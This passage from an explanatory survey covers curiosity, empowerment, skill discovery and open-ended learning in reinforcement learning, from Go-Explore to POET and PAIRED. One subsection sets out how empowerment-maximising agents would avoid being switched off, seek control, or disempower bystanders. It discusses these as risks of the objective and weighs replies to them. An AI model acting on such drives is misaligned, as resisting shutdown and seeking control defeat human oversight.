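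Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a promising place but fails to get there because it keeps exploring on the way. If the route takes 100 exact moves, and the agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal random move at each step, it will get there only about once in 170 attempts.

Go-Explore fixes detachment by storing an archive of places it has reached, and derailment by going back to one of them before it starts exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe the full method. It groups similar situations into *cells*, in the simplest version by shrinking each screen to a coarse grey image, and then repeats four steps:

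1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is how often exploration has already reached that cell. A cell with C = 99 is a tenth as likely to be chosen as one with C = 0.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the agent keeps moving in one direction.
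4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, store the new route instead.

The visit counts work much like a curiosity bonus, but they determine where the agent starts exploring instead of adding an intrinsic reward. This first phase produces sequences of actions that work only if the game behaves exactly the same way each time. In a second phase, a neural network learns from the best sequences, with sticky actions switched on, until it can cope with variation.

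The trained agents averaged 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618 under the same conditions. In Pitfall!, they averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463. When the researchers defined the cells by the player's room, position, level and keys, the score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

The team also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

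A real robot can't reload a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a version that learned to travel back to a chosen cell by itself. It averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, but it still used cells based on the player's room and position. These results therefore don't show how well it would do without that information.

### Never Give Up: novelty that returns in each game

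Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, kept the curiosity bonus but made part of it start afresh in every game. The bonus is

rⁱ = r(episode) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor measures novelty within the current game, or *episode*. The agent starts each game with an empty memory and stores the features of every observation, using an inverse model to concentrate on what it can control. It then compares each new observation with the most similar ones in memory:

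r(episode) = 1 / (√S + 0.001)

S is the sum of the similarities, each between 0 and 1, and works like a visit count. If four stored observations are almost identical to the current one and the rest are very different, S is about 4 and the bonus is about 0.5. If the ten nearest observations are all at a typical distance, each has a similarity of about 0.001, so S is about 0.01 and the bonus is about 10.

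The second factor measures novelty over the agent's lifetime, using the error e from random network distillation:

α = 1 + (e − average error) / standard deviation of the error

If the error is three standard deviations above average, α is 4 and the bonus is four times as large. If the error is average or lower, the formula uses 1 instead of α, so familiarity from earlier games never cancels the bonus for the current game. The agent still gets a reward for passing through a familiar room once per game, which encourages it to go back towards the unexplored rooms beyond.

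A bonus that never disappears could also permanently distract the agent from the score. The researchers therefore trained one network to follow 32 policies, with the weight β of the bonus ranging from 0 to 0.3. Policies with a high β explore, while the policy with β = 0 is trained only to maximize the score. The researchers used the β = 0 policy for testing.

After 35 billion frames per game, the agent averaged 10,400 in Montezuma's Revenge, 8,400 in Pitfall! and 100,000 in Private Eye, and beat the human baseline in 51 of 57 games. In a simpler version with one policy, removing the lifetime factor lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised it in Pitfall! from 9,400 to 15,200. The researchers suggest that Pitfall! scores improved because many of its rooms look alike, its on-screen timer creates false novelty, and the attraction to danger is especially harmful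 there.

### Agent57 passes the human baseline in every game

Later in 2020, *Agent57* (2020) reported the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. The agent builds on Never Give Up and uses a "meta-controller" to choose between policies during training, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, so the balance between exploring and scoring can change as it learns (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*, 2021). In Solaris, Agent57 scored about 44,200, compared with an average of 4,900 for Never Give Up and 12,327 for humans. In Skiing, where scores are negative, it only just passed the human average, with −4,203 against −4,336.

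Agent57 trained for 90 billion frames per game, which would take a person almost 48 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares it with a successor called MEME. In the game Alien, Agent57 scored only 3,094 points after a billion frames, less than half the human average, and 252,890 after the full 90 billion. MEME scored 41,049, well above the human average, after 200 million frames.

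Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were easier because they were mostly deterministic, without sticky actions. They say Go-Explore reached the same milestone at about the same time under the stricter rules. But they ran the second phase of training in only 11 games, because earlier algorithms already played the others well.

### Do bonuses help in other games?

None of these results shows how much of the improvement came from curiosity, because each team also changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training or the rules of the test. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues kept those things fixed in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented in 2020). The team included Bellemare, who had led the work on pseudo-counts. They added different bonuses to Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and compared them with *ε-greedy* exploration,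 in which the agent occasionally acts at random, as DQN did. The table shows some of the average scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions.

| Game | Random actions only | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation | Inverse-model curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
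| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 |

All the exploration bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but the newer ones did little or no better than pseudo-counts, a method from 2016. Across 60 games, bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. Tuning two of the methods on easier games didn't change this. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except for random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. A method that uses no bonus, and instead adds adjustable noise to the network's weights, gave the most consistent improvement across the games.

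Methods can get similar scores for different reasons. In Venture every method beat the human average, so the game was no longer a hard test of exploration for a learner as good as Rainbow. In Pitfall! every method failed, which suggests that neither these bonuses nor random actions were enough.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without succeeding many times. This would fit the 2016 results, where bonuses helped weaker learning algorithms in several games.

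One could object that the comparison left out techniques that make bonuses work. In an earlier version of the comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only the bonus from random network distillation, without other parts of the method that had been critical to its score.

Never Give Up shows that curiosity can still help a strong learner a great deal. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their learning algorithm with and without curiosity, and the full method raised the average score from 2,300 to 10,400 in Montezuma's Revenge, from about −4 to 8,400 in Pitfall!, and from 32,500 to 100,000 in Private Eye. But the gain in Gravitar was small, the averages in Solaris and Venture fell, and the median score across all 57 games was lower with curiosity (about 1,350% of the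 human baseline) than without it (1,452%). The evidence supports using curiosity when rewards are extremely rare, but not adding it to every task.

### Recent tests outside Atari

The tests from 2025 and 2026 are much smaller, and most don't measure success at a task. Hou and colleagues counted the places their agents visited, and Bhaskara and Wang measured prediction error. These experiments don't show whether better exploration or prediction helps an agent do something useful.

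In 2025, Quadros and colleagues tested agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an eight-by-eight grid, with no extrinsic reward until the end. An agent without a bonus failed to learn. Of the three runs with a novelty bonus, one usually earned an average reward above 0.6, another earned 0.2 to 0.4, and the third earned almost nothing. When the researchers added a language model's rating of each new situation, two runs earned 0.3 to 0.5 and the third mostly failed. They concluded that the combination was better than novelty alone, but the best single run used only novelty.

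## How does an agent choose its own goals and skills?

Curiosity rewards an agent for what it observes or learns. Other intrinsic rewards are for *competence*, or what the agent can reliably bring about. An agent rewarded for competence may look for positions that leave it many options (*empowerment*), practise skills with visibly different results, or set its own goals and work on those where it is improving. Empowerment raises a safety concern because it directly rewards an agent for having control.

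### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and its later observations. Engineers use this term for the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through a communication line. Here the actions are the message and the environment is the line. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism, so an action that makes no perceptible difference doesn't count.

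The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(a ; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of K actions, s′ is the state it leads to, and I is the *mutual information* between them, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing between sequences, because empowerment measures what the agent could do from s, not what it does.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that when each action's result is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor, one action can take it to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it can reach only three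 squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore leaves the corner. If it looks three steps ahead, it has 125 possible sequences of actions, but they lead to only 25 different squares from open floor (4.64 bits) and 10 from the corner (3.32 bits).

Empowerment largely avoids the noisy television problem. If the robot on open floor also has the television's remote control, it can choose whether the picture changes but not which picture comes next. Pressing the remote's button adds a sixth distinguishable result, so the robot's empowerment rises only to log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits.

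Empowerment gives an agent no reason to learn. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say in *Empowerment* that the measure is not designed for exploration. It identifies good positions once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and an agent with high empowerment may stay in a place it knows little about. The paper treats empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

### Estimating empowerment

The standard way to calculate channel capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to go through every action sequence and every state. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. The number of states can be far larger, since even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. The algorithm also requires the probability of each result, which an agent in an unfamiliar place doesn't know.

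Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact calculation with a *variational* estimate, which uses a neural network to find a lower bound on the true value:

I(a ; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[ log q(a | s, s′) ]

H is the entropy of the action sequences, a measure of how varied they are. The network q, called the decoder, works like the inverse model in curiosity methods, but predicts a whole sequence of actions. The second term is zero if the decoder always assigns probability 1 to the correct sequence, and negative otherwise. A poor decoder can therefore only make the bound too low.

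Suppose the robot in the corner picks its five actions equally often. Three of them leave it where it is, so even the best decoder cannot tell those three apart, and the bound is 1.37 bits. If the robot instead aims for each of the three reachable squares equally often, using one action for each, the decoder can always identify the action and the bound rises to the true 1.58 bits. Training alternates between improving the decoder on past experience and adjusting the agent's imagined action sequences to make them varied but identifiable.

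In rooms with at most 400 states, the estimates gave the same best positions as exact calculation: the centre of a large room, the middle of a cross-shaped one, and the area near the doors when there were two rooms. Mohamed and Rezende then tried worlds with moving parts, using images and no extrinsic reward. Empowerment was high around a box that the agent could push and low around one that it couldn't. In two rooms with a locked door, the best position was next to the key until the agent had it, and then near the door. An agent in a maze built a wall to stop a flow of lava, and another learned to run away from a predator. Nobody had specified these sensible behaviours, although the worlds were small and the agents planned only five steps ahead.

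A robot arm with continuous movements and perfect sensors could tell apart infinitely many positions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds noise to the sensors, which keeps the capacity finite.

### Learning skills that a network can tell apart

The same mathematics can produce a set of skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, after the paper's title. A *skill* here is a policy that receives a number z as an extra input and behaves differently for each z. Training repeats four steps:

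1. Pick z at random, with equal chances, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the agent act with that z.
3. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to guess z from each state the agent visits.
4. Reward the agent when the discriminator can guess correctly.

The reward for visiting state s is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the chance of picking that skill. With four skills, p(z) is ¼. If the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly, q is 1 and the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 (DIAYN uses natural logarithms, so the unit is not bits). If it gives the correct skill a probability of one half, the reward is 0.69, and if it can only guess, the reward is zero. The agent and the discriminator are on the same side, unlike in methods where two networks compete, and this makes training more stable.

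Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the method as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. They kept p(z) fixed to avoid a problem with an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control. That method learned which skills to pick, and it soon picked only a handful because the skills that were already diverse got all the practice.

Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line. The researchers then trained a controller to choose between these skills, which allowed the cheetah to jump hurdles and the ant to visit five points in order. Standard algorithms and a curiosity method did poorly on these tasks. Starting from a DIAYN skill also sped up learning on the usual running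 and hopping tasks. But that comparison left out the time spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a reward need not be counted or that the time can be spread over many later tasks.

### Why distinguishable skills can be useless

The discriminator needs only one reliable difference between skills to tell them apart. Suppose a humanoid robot has four skills and stands still in all of them, but holds one finger at a different angle in each. The discriminator can infer z from the finger's angle, so every skill earns the full reward of 1.39, even though the robot has learned nothing about walking. Trivial differences like this are easier to find when an observation contains more numbers.

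Eysenbach and colleagues saw part of this problem, and their method also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts at random near another will reach the same states and become hard to recognise, so the skills have to move apart. This isn't always enough. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, observe that earlier methods did well only when people had picked out a few relevant measurements. DIAYN also lets people make this choice, and the ant did better at its navigation task when the discriminator was given only the ant's centre of mass.

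*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) makes the human choice explicit by having the user supply a function that rates how similar two skills are, from 0 to 1. The *Vendi Score* turns these ratings into an effective number of different skills, which is the agent's reward. Eight identical skills score 1, eight completely dissimilar skills score 8, and four pairs of identical skills score 4 if the pairs are completely dissimilar from one another. When similarity was measured by how much the skills' paths overlapped, eight untrained skills scored 2.646, and eight skills from a method of the same family as DIAYN scored 7.617.

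When Lintunen trained agents on the score itself, in a simple two-dimensional world, different similarity functions produced different kinds of variety. One produced skills that moved off at different angles, and another produced skills that covered areas of different sizes. The robot with the finger would gain nothing if the function compared only where it had walked. But someone has to know in advance that walking matters and fingers don't, and unsupervised learning was meant to work without that kind of knowledge. Lintunen has not yet tested whether the skills help with later tasks.

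### Agents that set their own goals

DIAYN's skills are only numbers until training links each one to a behavior. An agent can also start with goals it could describe, such as "the red cube is on the left side of the table". It chooses a goal, attempts it, checks whether it succeeded, and uses the result to choose the next one. To choose well, it can track *competence progress*, the change in how often it succeeds at each kind of goal. This is the counterpart of learning progress in prediction.

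Sébastien Forestier and colleagues in 2017 and Cédric Colas and colleagues in 2019 developed systems of this type. According to Lintunen, the 2019 system divides the possible goals into modules and favours those where the agent's success is either rising or falling. A fall counts because it suggests that the agent is forgetting something and should practise it again. In the following invented example, a robot arm divides its practice in proportion to the size of the change:

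| Kind of goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Size of change | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Push a cube | 40% | 60% | 20 points | two thirds |
| Lift a cube | 90% | 80% | 10 points | one third |
| Stack two cubes | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The arm stops practising what it has mastered and spends little time on stacking, which is still too hard. It needs to try stacking now and then, though, or it would never find out that learning to push and lift had made stacking possible.

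Chance can look like progress here too. If the goal is for a coin to land heads, the true success rate is always 50%, but two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Since rises and falls both count, these differences don't cancel out. Batches of 500 reduce the average difference to about 2.5 points, but the agent takes much longer to notice real progress.

Meier and Mujika's agent creates new goals without a list of modules or a measure of competence progress. A neural network serves as the reward function, and each version of the network is a goal. Once the agent can reach the places that the current version rewards, it goes there and then acts at random for a while. The reward network then learns to give high scores to the places the agent has just discovered and low scores to everywhere its earlier policies could already reach. The agent trains on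 the new reward, starting from what it learned for the last one, and the cycle repeats.

The first test was a maze with a danger zone, where an agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to reach the far corner. An agent using this method got there after roughly 40 goals. The full method reused old knowledge in three ways, and when any one of them was removed, the agent got stuck after about 19 to 29 goals on average. On simulated robots, the method worked with all the measurements rather than a hand-picked few. A humanoid learned to run in all directions and to jump on one leg, and it ran as fast as an agent that had trained for tens of millions of steps on the ordinary task reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected the first key and reached several rooms, well short of the best curiosity methods.

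### The objection that empowerment means seeking control

Many AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent would seek power as a means to almost any goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power. No such argument is needed for an agent rewarded for empowerment, because its reward measures its control over its surroundings.

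Being switched off is the clearest case, because an agent that is off can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid it. They meant this as a point in its favour, since it might explain how animals behave. But the calculation that made Mohamed and Rezende's agent run from a predator would also make it avoid a person reaching for the off switch, if it could foresee being switched off.

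The drive extends only as far as the agent looks ahead, and an agent that looks five steps ahead in a grid can do little harm. So the experiments so far don't show what a highly capable agent with this reward would do. The objection is to the reward itself, and better planning would make the problem worse.

### Rewarding the empowerment of a person

One reply is to reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it serves. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested this as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants, because it only has to leave them with more options. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues accept that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a "general power-seeking agent", and argue that their approach avoids this by empowering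 the user.

The idea has been applied to a language model that suggests code. When programmers type something predictable, their keystrokes have little influence on how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To find these points, a language model estimates the probability of each continuation of an existing program, and the assistant trains on the longest one above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16 (about 0.06) and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The first three together have a probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.03, so the suggestion ends after the third.

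Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% said they would prefer to use the empowering one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They may have preferred it because its suggestions were about half as long. However, Ellis and colleagues found in tests with a simulated programmer that a strict length limit could produce a similar acceptance rate but led to fewer correct programs. All the tasks were competition-style problems, and the method uses a rough upper bound on the empowerment of a single keystroke or word, not the user's control over a whole project.

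Helping one person can also take options away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with movable boxes. The table shows how often a trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
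|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Rewarding empowerment worked at least as well as guessing the user's goal, and much better when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. To use this reward in a busy office, an assistant would also need to know what everyone there could do.

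A more basic problem is that a person can have many options and still be unable to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person has three steps and four possible goals. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person seven unrelated switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant locks the switches and lets the person reach any goal at any step. This allows only 13 possible histories (four goals at three different times, or no goal at all), or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore provide the switches and block the goals.

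The reply also doesn't settle whether an assistant rewarded for a person's empowerment would let that person switch it off. A working off switch gives the person one more option, which is a reason for the assistant to keep it working. But if the assistant has made the person far more capable, switching it off would remove many other options, so the reward could count against allowing it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose instead to measure how likely people would be to reach each of many possible goals if they tried, allowing for human error and the presence of many people. The useless switches would not count under this measure, because they leave every goal out of reach. But the measure depends on which goals are listed, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, warn that a robot could manipulate that choice. They don't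 consider either measure a safe objective on its own.

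## What makes learning open-ended, and how do systems invent their own tasks?

The robot arm that divided its practice between pushing and lifting cubes will eventually master every goal on its list and have nothing left to learn. An *open-ended* system, by contrast, keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Researchers have tried to build such systems by having them generate their own training tasks. The systems can generate endless tasks fairly easily, but most of the difficulty is in generating tasks worth learning.

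### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as research papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer has a statistical model that learns from past artifacts and predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the model's average error on artifact number T when it has learned from only the first t. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

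- *Novelty*: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability*: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be even harder for it to predict, but while it keeps learning, it gets better at predicting any given artifact.

Suppose a student reads a mathematics textbook with infinitely many chapters, and the error in predicting chapter T after reading t chapters is T − t.

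| Chapters read | Error on chapter 4 | Error on chapter 5 | Error on chapter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

The definition excludes the noisy television that distracted curious agents. If a screen shows random noise, the observer can learn the odds of each picture. After that, all later pictures are equally hard to predict, so there is no novelty. If someone instead keeps switching the screen to new, unrelated channels, each channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help predict it. A longer history therefore doesn't reduce the prediction error, so the screen isn't learnable.

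AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, passes both tests if the artifacts are the policies it produced during training. It played winning moves that human professionals would almost never have chosen. People who studied its play got better results against it, but training kept producing policies that beat them. Hughes and colleagues therefore count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, though only within Go.

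### Why the observer matters

New aircraft designs would be open-ended only for someone who finds them novel and can learn how they work, such as an engineering student. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but could never learn how they work. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and find none of them new.

In Go, too, an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in any policy. The system would surprise an average player earlier in its training than it would an expert, but the average player would eventually stop learning from it because its play had become too strange to imitate. Hughes and colleagues also point out that novelty and learnability don't guarantee that a system has explored everything. Researchers have found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and are simple enough for amateurs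 to learn.

The observer also determines what counts as interesting, because the error measures only the features that the observer tries to predict. A research student reading another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and focus on the methods. The student has to choose what to measure before seeing the papers. Otherwise, the student could discard them, invent a line of research, and credit the laboratory with it.

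Memory sets another limit. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles in a sensible order may find them open-ended for years. But if they forget what a derivative is, they will find the article on the chain rule harder, and reading more will no longer help. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the definition only up to some time horizon. All practical claims about open-endedness have such a horizon, since nobody can watch a system forever.

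Researchers can measure open-endedness by fixing an observer and testing that observer's predictions. Two teams that choose different observers can disagree about the same system and both be right. The choice also matters for safety, because a system that outgrew human understanding would no longer be open-ended for people, although a machine with a better memory might go on learning from it. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority.

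### Three other definitions

An earlier proposal, by Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley in 2014, concerned evolution. As Hughes and colleagues summarise it, they gave four conditions that an evolving population must meet to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
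4. The way the system encodes individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

These four conditions are necessary, but a population could meet them all and still stagnate. They are a useful checklist for designers, and the fourth has proved especially hard to meet.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, looked for the simplest property that all open-ended processes share. They call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, but the observer doesn't have to learn from any of them. They acknowledge that this definition admits trivial cases. If the observer has a low standard for novelty, it includes an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and a robot that tries to go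 slightly faster each time while approaching its top speed. They suggest using more demanding observers, or requiring the system to invent new *kinds* of goal. The definition of Hughes and colleagues excludes counting without either change, because an observer who has noticed the pattern can predict every later number.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that neither definition requires the agent to get better at anything. It could keep producing policies that are new and learnable but no more successful. They look instead at how much an agent has to know to earn a given reward. The *bit-equivalent* of an average reward ρ is

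B(ρ) = min I(θ ; A), over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I is mutual information, as in empowerment. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

Zhu and Van Roy apply this to *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as which slot machine to play, and its choice affects only the immediate payout. Naming the best of eight machines takes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so no reward ever requires more than 3 bits and the environment isn't open-ended. Measuring each payout to a million decimal places doesn't change this, because the extra digits don't help the agent choose.

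Their open-ended example is equivalent to an endless row of switches. Each has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent receives the total value of the switches it turns on, plus some noise. Only about 16% of the switches have a positive value. An agent that knows the values of 100 switches can turn on just the good ones and receive about 8.3 on average. With 200 it can receive about 16.7, and there are always more switches to learn about. An agent that only ever considers the first 100 can use at most 100 bits of information, one for each choice between on and off. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence so far, also fails, because it turns on far too many untested switches. An agent can succeed by gradually extending the range of switches it considers.

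This definition provides something that was missing, but so far it covers only bandit problems, where actions have no lasting effects. It also assumes a fixed reward, which an agent that invents its own tasks may not have. Novelty and learnability are still the more useful test for such agents.

### Novelty search

Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a population of programs and keep the ones that score best. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *novelty search* ignores the score. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), describes it as selecting programs purely by how much their behaviour differs from that of earlier programs in an archive.

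A search algorithm can sometimes reach a goal fastest by ignoring it. Suppose the exit of a maze is ten metres north of a robot, behind a wall, and the only way round begins by going south. An algorithm that selects robots for getting close to the exit will keep those that press against the wall and discard those that go south. Under novelty search, a robot that stops at the wall soon scores low because the archive already contains many that stopped there. The algorithm instead keeps robots that end up further and further south, until one finds its way round. Lehman and Stanley first showed that the method worked in misleading mazes like this one and on two-legged walking.

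The intermediate solutions that lead to a discovery are called *stepping stones*, and they often look nothing like the final result. Go-Explore stored places in an archive for much the same reason. But novelty search still uses a fixed maze, which contains only so many useful behaviours. Jonathan Brant and Stanley addressed this in 2017 by evolving mazes along with the programs that solve them. A program can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one program solves it. The mazes grow more complex, but the algorithm discards any maze that no current program can solve, even if one could soon learn to.

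### POET: evolving courses and walkers together

POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, keeps such problems and trains agents to solve them. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

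POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. Make slightly altered copies of the existing courses, for instance with wider gaps. A course qualifies for copying only once its own walker scores at least 200. Keep a copy if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, so that the new course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and give priority to the copies least like earlier courses.
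2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. From time to time, try every walker on every other course, and replace a course's walker if another one does better.

In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along on its knees. At iteration 400, POET put a copy of this walker on a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. It eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. The kneeling walker could cross flat ground without standing up, and 3,000 more iterations barely changed how it moved.

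Wang and colleagues then tested whether direct training could solve courses that POET had invented and solved. They ran the same learning algorithm five times on each course, starting each time from an untrained walker.

| Course solved by POET (pass mark 230) | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
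| Mixed gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first dangerous obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. A fairer comparison was a *curriculum* that began with flat ground and gradually made the course more like the target, using as much computation as POET had used. It often produced walkers that could complete courses at the easiest of three levels of difficulty, but not at the two harder ones. Transfers were also essential to POET, which solved no courses at the hardest level when the researchers switched them off. About half of the roughly 19,000 transfer attempts in each run found a better walker for a course.

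These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. POET might never have produced anything like a hard course they designed themselves, and they say it can't guarantee reaching a chosen target. Still, the results show that a walker can learn some skills through detours that direct training and a steady increase in difficulty don't provide.

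POET can also run out of new challenges. It describes each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and once walkers can cross every terrain these numbers allow, it cannot invent a harder one. The fourth of Soros and Stanley's conditions concerns this kind of limit. *Enhanced POET* (2020), by largely the same team, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

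### PAIRED: rewarding a level designer for regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are hand-picked. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a neural network to design levels of suitable difficulty. Their method, PAIRED, uses three agents. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train, the *antagonist* is a second agent that attempts the same levels, and the *designer* places the walls, the starting point and the goal. The designer's reward is the *regret*:

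regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The table compares this with the reward for a simpler designer that is paid only for making the protagonist fail.

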